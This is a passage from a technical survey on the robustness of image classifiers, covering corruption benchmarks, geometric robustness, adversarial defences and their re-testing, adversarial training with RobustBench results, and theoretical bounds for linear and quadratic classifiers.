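- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 damaged versions of the test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions and supplied four others to use during development.

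Some corruptions are harder than others, so they scored each classifier relative to AlexNet. Let $E_{s,c}$ be a classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

In an invented example, suppose AlexNet's error rates on motion blur are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95%, and a new classifier's are 40, 50, 65, 80 and 90%. The sums are 395 and 325, so the new classifier's corruption error is 325/395, or 82%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the corruption errors for all 15 corruptions. AlexNet's mCE is 100% by definition, and lower is better.

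A classifier can have a lower mCE than AlexNet just because it makes fewer errors on all images, damaged or not. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculated a relative version, which first subtracts each classifier's error on clean images. If the clean errors in the example are 44% for AlexNet and 24% for the new classifier, AlexNet's five error rates exceed its clean error by a total of 175 percentage points, and the new classifier's exceed its clean error by 205. The relative corruption error is 205/175, or 117%. Damage therefore raises the new classifier's error rate more than AlexNet's, even though the new classifier is more accurate at every severity.

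In the first results, ResNet-50's mCE was 76.7%, well below AlexNet's 100%, but its relative mCE was 105%, slightly above AlexNet's. Its corruption errors ranged from 57% for brightness to 89% for glass blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet came mostly from better accuracy in general and that robustness to corruption had barely changed. The table also includes DenseNet, which combines features from more layers, and ResNeXt, which combines features from parallel branches, with larger versions of each.

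| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4% | 84.6% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but had a lower mCE, so clean accuracy does not determine robustness to corruption. Larger networks did better within each design. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, also helped. Training ResNet-50 on both ordinary images and copies repainted in the styles of artworks lowered its mCE from 76.7% to 69.3%.

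ImageNet-C scores from different papers may not be directly comparable. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways. It reports both the mCE and a plain average of the error rates. These measures are not interchangeable, because the mCE also depends on AlexNet's errors.

### Models trained on images from the web

ImageNet-C has since lost much of its value for comparing the strongest models. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent models' scores on it are saturating, leaving little room to improve. By 2019, scale and augmentation had produced gains in models trained mainly on ImageNet. Newer models also learn from enormous collections of web images, which already contain blur and JPEG artefacts. A high score may therefore mean that a model copes well with unfamiliar damage, or only that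 it saw similar damage in training.

Li and colleagues designed six new distortions that should be unfamiliar even to models trained on web images. These seriously challenged current models, including Gemini and GPT-4o, but the best models still matched or outperformed the best human observers. This reverses the results of the 2017 and 2018 comparisons led by Robert Geirhos, who is a co-author of the new study. If the distortions are absent from the training data, familiarity cannot fully explain the progress since then.

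Web-scale training does not make every model robust. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests a version of CLIP, a family of models trained on images and their captions. The model's accuracy averaged 25.7% over the 15 corruptions, with 13.0% under Gaussian noise and 55.0% under changed brightness. A method that adapts the model during testing raised the average only to 26.3%.

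Other models lose much less accuracy. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), glass blur reduced the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 by 9.4%. Frost reduced the accuracy of a simple classifier built on the features of DINO v2, another large model, by 3.3% on Food101, a collection of food photographs. The two papers' figures cannot be ranked against each other because they describe different models and tests. But a review of such models, *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), calls their robustness to noise and image transformations a persistent challenge.

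### Rotation, translation and scaling

A small rotation moves almost every pixel, so the l2 norm is a poor measure of its size. For example, if the only white pixel in a black image has value 1 and moves one place to the right, the l2 distance between the old and new images is √2. The distance is still √2 if the pixel moves ten places.

Manitest, which Fawzi and Frossard introduced in 2015, solves this problem by measuring distance along a path. All the rotated, shifted and scaled versions of one image form a surface in the space of images. The size of a transformation is the length of the shortest path along this surface from the original image to the transformed one. In the example, the white pixel has to pass through every position on the way, and each step adds 1.41, so ten steps give a length of 14.1. Robustness at an image is the length of the shortest path to a version that the classifier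 labels differently, usually divided by the norm of the image. This is the pointwise robustness of earlier sections, with geometric changes in place of arbitrary pixel changes.

To find that path, Manitest lays a grid over the possible transformations and works outward from the original image until the label changes. This gives the smallest transformation on the grid that changes the label. Fawzi and colleagues report in their 2017 review that deep classifiers tolerated geometric change better than shallow ones, but that small deformations still changed their labels on simple tasks.

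The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of transformation parameters. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) therefore replaced the grid with a search that resembles DeepFool. The algorithm, ManiFool, calculates a small pixel change that would bring the image closer to another class, keeps only the part of that change that a geometric transformation can produce, and applies the corresponding transformation. It repeats these steps until the label changes. When there are many classes, it searches toward each of the most probable alternatives and keeps the smallest successful transformation.

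Kanbak and colleagues compared ManiFool and Manitest on a small CNN, using 1,000 MNIST digits. For combined rotation, translation and scaling, ManiFool found an average distance of 1.26 in 3.1 seconds per image, while Manitest found 1.25 in 29.5 seconds. ManiFool's largest overestimate was for translation alone, at 1.68 compared with Manitest's 1.54.

The greater speed made it possible to test ImageNet networks. Kanbak and colleagues found that small and sometimes imperceptible transformations changed the labels that AlexNet, VGG and ResNet networks assigned to images. Deeper networks were more robust within the VGG and ResNet families, but not always between them, since ResNet-18 was less robust than VGG-16 despite having more layers. More parameters did not guarantee greater robustness either, as VGG-16 has more than ResNet-50 but was less robust.

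### Geometric robustness and network size

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers on images that were rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 22.4 pixels in each direction and scaled by up to 10%, with all these changes applied together. Its tool, GeoRobust, treats the possible combinations as a four-dimensional box. It first calculates the margin at the centre of the box, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. A negative margin means the transformation changes the classifier's label. GeoRobust then cuts the box into thirds and repeats the calculation, concentrating on the pieces most likely to contain a lower margin.

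GeoRobust also uses the steepest slope seen so far to estimate how low the margin could fall between the points it has tried. An image counts as verified if this estimate stays above zero. The result would be a guarantee if the method used a true upper limit on the slope, called a Lipschitz constant. The steepest slope among sampled points could be lower than the true maximum, so verified accuracy here is weaker than the certified accuracy defined earlier. The table gives some of the results.

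| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under worst transformation found | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gMLP | 19 | 78.0% | 40.8% | 36.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 22 | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 45 | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 79.4% | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| BEiT | 65 | 83.8% | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| WideResNet-50 | 69 | 81.6% | 49.4% | 40.0% |
| ViT, 16-pixel patches | 86 | 81.4% | 41.2% | 34.2% |
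| ViT, 32-pixel patches | 88 | 75.6% | 23.4% | 19.0% |
| Swin | 88 | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| Large BEiT | 230 | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |
| Large ViT, 16-pixel patches | 300 | 83.4% | 49.2% | 40.2% |

Wang, Xu and colleagues concluded that geometric robustness rises with the number of parameters, but the link in their published figures is weak. Across all 18 networks, the correlation between parameter count and accuracy under the worst transformation found is about 0.4, and much of this comes from the two largest networks. The rank correlation is about 0.2.

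The large versions of BEiT and ViT beat their smaller counterparts. But the two smaller ViTs have nearly the same number of parameters and their scores differ by almost 18 points, so patch size may matter more than network size. Wang, Xu and colleagues also suggested that extra depth helps more than extra width. WideResNet-50, a widened ResNet-50, scored lower than the deeper ResNet-101, but it is the only widened ResNet in the comparison.

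### Average damage and the worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average. If the corruption c comes from a set C, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\big].$$

Adversarial robustness replaces this average with the lowest value over all allowed perturbations. The average is much easier to measure. Accuracy on 10,000 randomly chosen damaged images has a standard error of at most half a percentage point, so the estimate is close to the true average, but an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

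The average applies only to the kinds of damage in the test and may be a poor guide to performance on others, as Geirhos and colleagues' two kinds of noise show. It also depends on how often each kind occurs. ImageNet-C gives frosted glass the same weight as fog, but a roadside camera would encounter fog more often.

Good average accuracy is also weak evidence about the worst case when the perturbation can move in many directions. For noise spread over all the pixels, the theory predicts that the gap between random and chosen perturbations grows with the square root of the input dimension. Geometric changes have only a few parameters, so trying many at random comes close to finding the worst. GeoRobust's search over rotation, translation and scaling reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 74% on clean images to 46%, and random sampling reduced it to 49%.

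### Gains that carry over

Some improvements extend beyond the perturbations that produced them. Kanbak and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network further on the label-changing transformations that ManiFool had found. After one pass through the data, the network's average distance to a label change rose from 1.13 to 1.78. Training on random transformations of comparable size raised it only to 1.55. Training on ManiFool's transformations also reduced errors under random transformations, by more than 20% at one of the sizes tested, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.6%.

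Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence can fail against an attacker and still help with ordinary noise, blur and weather. They tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence against small l-infinity perturbations that other researchers had already broken with stronger attacks. On a reduced version of ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark of image sequences that change slightly from frame to frame, a ResNet-50's label flipped 41% less often with the defence.

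Other changes help with one kind of robustness and harm another. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, lowered VGG-19's mCE from 88.9% to 81.6% but made its labels less stable on ImageNet-P. Adversarial training can have little effect on geometric robustness. Wang, Xu and colleagues tested an Inception v3 trained on adversarial perturbations. Under the worst geometric transformation found, its accuracy was 30.6%, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary version.

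## Robustness claims based on experiments alone, and their re-testing

Adversarial logit pairing's inventors considered it robust because most of the attacks they tried failed. Stronger attacks later defeated it, although it still helped with ordinary image damage. Researchers proposed many other defences on the same kind of evidence, which cannot rule out that an untried attack would succeed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) noted that this favours the attacker, who needs only one attack that works.

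Trial and error cannot prove that a classifier is robust, because there are too many possible perturbations to test. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. If each value may change by up to 8 in either direction, it has up to 17 options, and the image has up to 17^3072 perturbations, a number with about 3,780 digits. A search of 1,000 steps tests only 1,000 of them.

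### One network, four searches

A hypothetical network labels 940 of 1,000 test images correctly. Four researchers attack it under the same norm and maximum perturbation size, each with a better search than the last.

| Search | Images fooled | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94% |
| One gradient step | 140 | 80% |
| 20 smaller steps | 390 | 55% |
| 20 steps from each of ten starting points | 460 | 48% |
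| Search designed for this network | 910 | 3% |

The network is the same in every row. A researcher who stopped at 48% would have had a reason to trust that figure, since ten times the effort had lowered it by only seven points.

Let R be the true robust accuracy, and let $M_A$ be the share of images that the network labels correctly and that have a damaging perturbation which attack A misses. The measured figure is then

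$$\hat{R}_A = R + M_A, \qquad M_A \ge 0.$$

The error is always in the same direction, so averaging over several attacks does not cancel it. It is better to count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. A new defence can raise the measured figure by raising R, as intended, or by raising $M_A$, which only makes the test less accurate. Nobody can tell from the figure alone which has happened.

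### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, is an early example of a defence that mostly raised $M_A$. It trains one network in the usual way, then trains a second to reproduce the first one's class probabilities. During training, the softmax function divides the scores by a constant called the temperature. After training, the temperature returns to 1, so the scores are much larger than an ordinary network's. The defence cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

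Carlini and Wagner re-tested defensive distillation in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Their new attacks succeeded every time on networks trained with or without it, and they concluded that it did not significantly increase robustness.

A simplified example shows how the earlier attacks could fail. Suppose that a network has two classes and the correct class leads by 5 points. The slope of the usual training loss with respect to that lead is 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.007, which is small but usable. Multiplying every score by 100 keeps the scores in the same order, so every image keeps its label, and the decision boundary and the pointwise robustness Δ(x; f) stay the same. But the lead is now 500 and the slope is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which single-precision arithmetic, used by most networks, rounds to zero. With a zero gradient, the fast gradient sign method returns the original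 image, and the network appears perfectly robust.

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are of no use for finding damaging perturbations. Tests that rely on those gradients can then overstate the network's robustness because, as *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains, the damaging perturbations still exist and are only harder to find.

### Nine defences from one conference

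Researchers soon tried combining defences. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) examines several combinations, including detectors for perturbed images. Attacks designed for these combinations defeated them all with little distortion, and the combinations were not much harder to fool than their separate parts.

Athalye and colleagues then examined the papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They selected those that claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the network and excluded two defences that came with proofs, which left nine. They tested each defence under the norm and perturbation size for which its inventors had claimed robustness, so a successful attack could not be explained by a larger perturbation than the defence was meant to withstand.

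Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partially. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the six and to 5% and 9% for the other two. Some of the papers also combined their defence with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defence alone. The seventh defence kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. Athalye and colleagues say that its underlying principle gives no protection even on MNIST, but that the theoretically best attack failed because of imperfections in the real system.

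The defences masked their gradients in several ways. Some included a step without a usable slope. Rounding, for example, has a slope of zero almost everywhere, because a rounded value stays constant and then jumps. Others altered the image at random before classifying it, so a gradient calculated for one random draw was unreliable for the next. A few passed the image through a long repeated calculation in which the gradient shrank to nothing or grew without limit. In each case Athalye and colleagues found a usable substitute for the gradient, and the search worked again.

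They also listed five warning signs:

- a single-step attack beats one that takes many steps
- an attack without access to the gradient beats one that has it
- some images survive even when the perturbation may be as large as the attacker likes
- random sampling finds damaging perturbations that the gradient search misses
- a larger budget does not increase the success rate

All five signs are contradictions within the measurements. For example, an attacker with no limit on the perturbation size can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so a competent attack must always succeed. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already seen an attack fail this test in 2015, when the fast gradient sign method left some images correctly labelled at any ε.

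The list led researchers to treat the absence of its signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that the signs do not cover every case of masking and so cannot serve as a conclusive test. Athalye and colleagues had said much the same when they published the list.

### Thirteen more defences

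The 2018 study led more researchers to test defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence under test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that hardly any defence papers used them in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Newer defences still failed, which suggests that poor testing was not the only problem.

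Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Each had to illustrate a distinct idea, and where two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They reported the results for every defence they chose. All thirteen were less robust than claimed, and most gave no more protection than the baseline model without the defence. Tramèr and colleagues sent their findings to the inventors of each defence. All acknowledged that the attacks worked, except those of one defence, who did not reply.

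The attacks used in re-testing were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools. The original tests failed because their methods were flawed. Many researchers reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others ran searches that maximised a quantity that did not track the attack's success, so even a perfect search could have ended at a perturbation that did not fool the classifier.

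One of the thirteen, k-winners-take-all, replaces the usual nonlinear step with one that keeps only the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image can change which values survive, so the network's scores change abruptly and the gradient is useless to an attacker. Its inventors intended this. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one version, which also used adversarial training, to 0.16%.

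The thirteen defences were not a random sample, so the result does not imply that every published defence fails. Tramèr and colleagues also acknowledged that some of the underlying ideas might help if developed further. But all thirteen papers had passed peer review, and nearly all included an adaptive attack. A failed attack by a defence's own inventors is therefore weak evidence of robustness, even when they have followed the accepted rules.

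### Adversarial training

Adversarial training held up much better when re-tested. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on perturbed images in 2014. Madry and colleagues made the method much stronger in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, one of the nine ICLR papers, by treating it as the min-max problem of robust optimisation. In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds the perturbation, with an l-infinity norm of at most ε, that makes the loss J as large as possible for fixed weights θ. In the outer minimisation, the trainer chooses weights to minimise that worst-case loss.

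Madry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum by a search called projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random allowed perturbation and repeats the step

$$r \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(r + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x+r,\,y,\,\theta))\big).$$

Each step is a small version of the fast gradient sign method. Clipping then resets any pixel value that has passed the limit ε to that limit. With ε = 8/255 and a step size α of 2/255, a value that starts unchanged and always moves in the same direction reaches the limit after four steps. Training then updates the network's weights to classify the perturbed images correctly, and the search starts again on the next batch. With ten search steps, each round of training takes about nine times as long as an ordinary one.

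In their re-test, Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, just under 8/255. An ordinary network scores 0% at about this perturbation size. They found no sign of masked gradients, and their attacks did not invalidate the paper's claims. On the standard test now in use, the same defence scores 44.04%, so years of better attacks have lowered its measured accuracy by only about three points.

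The quality of the inner search matters a great deal. The only other defence among the nine that did not mask its gradients was a less compute-intensive form of adversarial training, which used single-step attacks for part of the process. It kept just 15% accuracy at about half the perturbation size. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combining adversarial training with a new idea were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak.

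These results do not prove robustness, because PGD may miss the worst perturbation. The loss it finds is a lower bound on the inner maximum. Adversarial training minimises this lower bound, so the true worst-case loss could still be high. The protection also depends on the norm used in training. Athalye and colleagues noted that training only on l-infinity perturbations gives limited robustness under other measures of perturbation size.

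### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers who test their own defenses have little incentive to choose the most damaging attacks. In *RobustBench* (2020), Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up a public ranking that tests every network with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Some of these attacks use the network's gradients and the rest use only its outputs, so masking the gradients does not stop all of them. *RobustBench* cites a large study in which AutoAttack lowered almost all the robustness figures reported in the original papers.

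Croce and colleagues also generally accepted only networks that have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and do not run an optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude most of the designs that had misled testers. Anyone with a better attack on a listed network can submit the result, and the ranking uses each network's lowest robust accuracy found so far.

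The table gives the best results as of April 2026 for the first row and May 2026 for the others. The May figures come from RobustBench's list of downloadable networks, which omits a few networks from the full ranking.

| Images | Norm and maximum size | Best robust accuracy | Same network, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
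| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

Ordinary networks score 0% on both CIFAR-10 tests and on ImageNet. The best l-infinity result for CIFAR-10 was 65.87% in late 2020 and has risen by about eight points in the more than five years since. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a higher ImageNet figure, 71.0% under AutoAttack with l-infinity perturbations, for a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images. RobustBench's download list does not include this network, so the figure rests on the paper's own evaluation.

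Robust networks also make more mistakes on unperturbed images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared RobustBench's networks with standard ones of the same architecture. In the l-infinity tests, the robust versions were on average 7.9 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less on clean ImageNet images. Establishing whether some loss of accuracy is unavoidable would require a theorem.

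Even a standard test can overestimate robustness. AutoAttack measured the MeanSparse network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 75.28%, which would have put it in first place. A different attack then reduced this to 73.10%, and the network now ranks second on RobustBench. Bunzel's paper, from July 2026, still calls it the most robust network based on the higher score. Other networks had larger corrections. One based on differential equations dropped from 71.28% to 64.20%, and one with k-winners-take-all dropped from 18.50% to 7.40%.

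### A predicted ceiling

The network in first place comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem on CIFAR-10. They ran adversarial training on WideResNets, which are ResNets with more filters in each layer, in eight sizes from 6 to 316 million parameters. The training sets contained 5 to 100 million synthetic images from generators of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. For perfect synthetic images, the main one reduces to

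$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where L is the loss (a mixture of clean and adversarial loss), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The fit determines the other letters, and α here is an exponent, not a step size. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows, but E remains however large both become. With worse images, both B and E change.

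According to the formulas, the previous record holder was too large for the compute used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and it reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for the larger network. With more compute, they reached the current record of 73.71%.

The long-range prediction is much less encouraging. In the fit above, E is 0.48, and the predicted loss is already 0.53 at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Predicted accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at about the same level and estimated that a network would need about 10³⁰ operations to match it, which would take 25,000 of the best processors of 2024 about 3,000 years.

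To find out why the curve might stop at 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team tried to classify the perturbed versions. Their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46% if people classified all the other images correctly. The team judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the perturbed picture no longer clearly showed its original class. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong class. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%.

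The invalid images show that the definition of robust accuracy wrongly assumes that the correct label stays correct under every allowed perturbation. If a change of 8/255 can make people see a horse as another animal, a classifier that agrees with them will be marked wrong. The exact number of such images is uncertain, because CIFAR-10 images are tiny and the three people also misclassified some of the unperturbed versions.

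The figure of 90% deserves less confidence. The record network took a little over 10²¹ operations to train, so the estimate of 10³⁰ extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude. It also assumes that the architecture and training method stay the same, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for better ones. The match with human accuracy may be a coincidence. The attack aimed its perturbations at the network, not at people, and Bartoldson and colleagues say their figure does not show how accurate people would be under an attack aimed at them. The network still led the CIFAR-10 ranking in April 2026, which fits the prediction of slow progress but is little evidence of where progress will end.

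### Whether careful testing is enough

Failed attacks do not prove that adversarial training makes networks robust, but one could reasonably trust it on that evidence. Cryptographers trust the standard ciphers, which nobody has proved secure, largely because skilled people have spent decades failing to break them. Croce and colleagues hold a similar view. They argue that a benchmark that restricts which networks it accepts can mostly estimate robustness accurately without a new attack for each network.

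A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness if the attack was likely to succeed on a fragile network. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that an image has a damaging perturbation. If the search finds existing perturbations 95% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to about 5%. If the network masks its gradients and the search finds existing perturbations only 5% of the time, a failure lowers it only to about 49%. The tester usually does not know which success rate applies.

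Some networks have a guaranteed minimum robust accuracy, which provides an independent check on attack results. For one small CNN in the RobustBench ranking, this minimum is 32.24%. AutoAttack measured 32.64%, so it missed damaging perturbations on at most 0.4% of the images. This is a strong result for the attack, but the network is only 44.73% accurate on clean images and may be easier to test than the leading networks, which have no such guarantee.

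For 93 of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks in RobustBench's l-infinity ranking, the lowest known robust accuracy is within 0.2 points of the AutoAttack score. This agreement may only reflect a lack of further testing, because RobustBench lists no result from any other attack for most of these networks. The five exceptions include some unusual designs, the kind that a fixed set of attacks is most likely to misjudge.

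So the reply is fairly convincing for adversarially trained networks of ordinary design, because many people have attacked them for years and the figures have moved by only a few points. It is much less convincing for a new type of defence, which has no such record. Tramèr and colleagues insist that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, so a sound test depends on the tester's skill and patience. An attacker with something to gain may well be more skilled and patient than the tester, and can start after the testing has finished.

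Even a perfect test would measure the robustness of only the network tested. Determining whether the data limit the robustness of every classifier of the same kind requires theorems. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard proved such theorems in 2015, starting with classifiers simple enough to allow an exact answer.

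## First theorems: limits for linear and quadratic classifiers

Fawzi and colleagues began their 2015 analysis with questions that attacks on individual networks could not settle. They asked what causes the instability, whether only deep networks have it, and whether a better training method can remove it or every deep network is inevitably fragile.

If the upper limit on robustness for a family of classifiers is low, no training method can exceed it without leaving the family or accepting more errors. Proving such a limit requires a formula that links a classifier's score at an image to the image's distance from the decision boundary. Fawzi and colleagues had such formulas for linear classifiers and for one type of quadratic classifier. They considered only two-class tasks but expected similar results for more classes.

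### The linear bound

Let the correct label y be 1 or −1, and let the classifier's answer be the sign of f(x) = w·x + b. Suppose that the two classes are equally common and that no image has an l2 norm above M. The distance from x to a flat boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖, so the average robustness is

$$\rho(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|f(x)|}{\|w\|}.$$

The next step is to get rid of the absolute value. When the classifier is right, f(x) has the same sign as y, and |f(x)| equals y f(x). When it is wrong, y f(x) is negative, and |f(x)| equals y f(x) + 2|f(x)|. Errors occur with probability R(f), the risk, so averaging over all images gives

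$$\mathbb{E}\,|f(x)| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,] + 2R(f)\,\max_x |f(x)|.$$

Let m₁ and m₋₁ be the class means, which are the average images of the two classes, taken pixel by pixel. Half the images have y = 1 and half have y = −1, so b cancels out of the first term, which becomes ½ w·(m₁ − m₋₁). A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so this is at most ½‖w‖‖m₁ − m₋₁‖. If b is zero, |f(x)| is at most M‖w‖ for the same reason. Dividing everything by ‖w‖ leaves

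$$\rho(f) \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|m_1 - m_{-1}\| + 2M R(f).$$

The weights have disappeared, so the limit is the same for every linear classifier with the same risk. With a non-zero intercept b, the last term doubles to 4M R(f). (This assumes that |b| is at most M‖w‖. A larger intercept would give every image the same label.)

For linear classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues define the distinguishability of a task as the distance between the class means, which depends only on the data. This distance tends to be small for photographs, because objects vary so much in position, size and pose that the average image of either class is a blur. A linear classifier may still separate two such classes accurately, but the bound then implies that it is fragile. It can be robust only if it makes errors, as a constant classifier does.

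### The quadratic bound

A quadratic classifier uses products of pairs of pixel values, so it can respond to whether two pixels are bright together. The theorem covers scores of the form

$$f(x) = x^{\mathsf T} A x = \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\,x_i x_j,$$

where A is a symmetric matrix and there is no linear or constant term. Such a matrix has d perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors. Moving a distance s from the origin along one of them changes the score by s² times a fixed number, the eigenvalue. A needs at least one positive and one negative eigenvalue, or the label could never change. The theorem also requires that neither the largest nor the most negative eigenvalue exceed the other in size by more than a factor K.

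The distance to the boundary has a simple upper limit here, though no simple formula. Suppose f(x) is positive and the most negative eigenvalue is −ν. Moving outward from x by a distance s along the corresponding eigenvector lowers the score by at least νs², so a move of √(f(x)/ν) is enough to reach the boundary. The same argument works for negative scores, so the distance is at most a constant times the square root of |f(x)|.

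The averaging then goes much as before, with one change. In place of the average image, each class has a matrix C of second moments, whose entry in row i and column j is the average of xᵢxⱼ over the class. For equally common classes, the result is

$$\rho(f) \;\le\; 2\sqrt{K\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\|C_1 - C_{-1}\|_* + 2M^2 R(f)\Big)}.$$

The starred norm is the nuclear norm, which for a symmetric matrix is the sum of the absolute eigenvalues. The published formula has M where the proof needs M², but this makes no difference when the risk is zero or the images have a norm of 1. If two classes have the same average image but different second moments, no linear classifier can be both accurate and robust, but the theorem does not rule out a quadratic one that is both.

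### The stripe example, worked through

The task with vertical and horizontal lines has only four possible images when each is two by two pixels, so it can be checked by hand. Pixels x₁ and x₂ are in the left column, x₃ and x₄ are in the right, and the brightness shift a is 0.05. In an image with a vertical line, the line's pixels are 1.05 and the others are 0.05. In an image with a horizontal line, the line's pixels are 0.95 and the others are −0.05.

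The linear classifier is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) − 1. It gives 0.1 for both vertical lines and −0.1 for both horizontal ones, so it makes no errors. Its weight vector has length 1, so its robustness is also 0.1, and subtracting 0.05 from every pixel of a vertical-line image is enough to reach the boundary. Each pixel averages 0.55 over the vertical lines and 0.45 over the horizontal ones, so the class means are 0.2 apart and the bound at zero risk is 0.1. The classifier attains this bound, so no linear classifier with zero risk can be more robust.

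Allowing the classifier to mislabel one of the four images raises the limit from 0.1 to about 1.6, more than the norm of any of the images. Fawzi and colleagues tested how tight the limit is for images of five by five pixels by checking every way a flat boundary can divide the ten images. The limit was exact at zero risk and, in their judgement, reasonably close elsewhere.

The quadratic classifier is (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃). Each bracket compares two diagonally opposite pixels, so any change in overall brightness cancels out. The product is 1 for both vertical lines and −1 for both horizontal ones. An image reaches the boundary when either bracket is zero. The smallest perturbation that does this lowers one pixel by 0.5 and raises the opposite one by 0.5, and its length is √0.5, or about 0.71. This makes the quadratic classifier about seven times as robust as the linear one, and the change to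 the image is plainly visible.

For the quadratic bound, K is 1 and the nuclear norm is 2 + 8a, or 2.4, so the bound is 2√1.2, or about 2.2. This is too high to be informative. The image with a line on the left and the image with a line along the top are 1.43 apart, and an error-free classifier must change its label at some point between them. The distances from the two images to that point add up to 1.43, so their average distance to the nearest label change is at most 0.714. The other two images form a similar pair. Therefore no error-free classifier can have a robustness above 0.714, and the quadratic classifier's robustness is close to that limit, at 0.707.

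Part of the excess is easy to remove. The proof divides the images into four groups, by class and by the classifier's answer, and recombining them adds a factor of 2 to the bound. Averaging over all images at once avoids this and lowers the bound to 1.1. Most of the remaining excess arises because the proof moves each image along a single eigenvector, while the shortest route to the boundary combines two.

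### Digits and photographs

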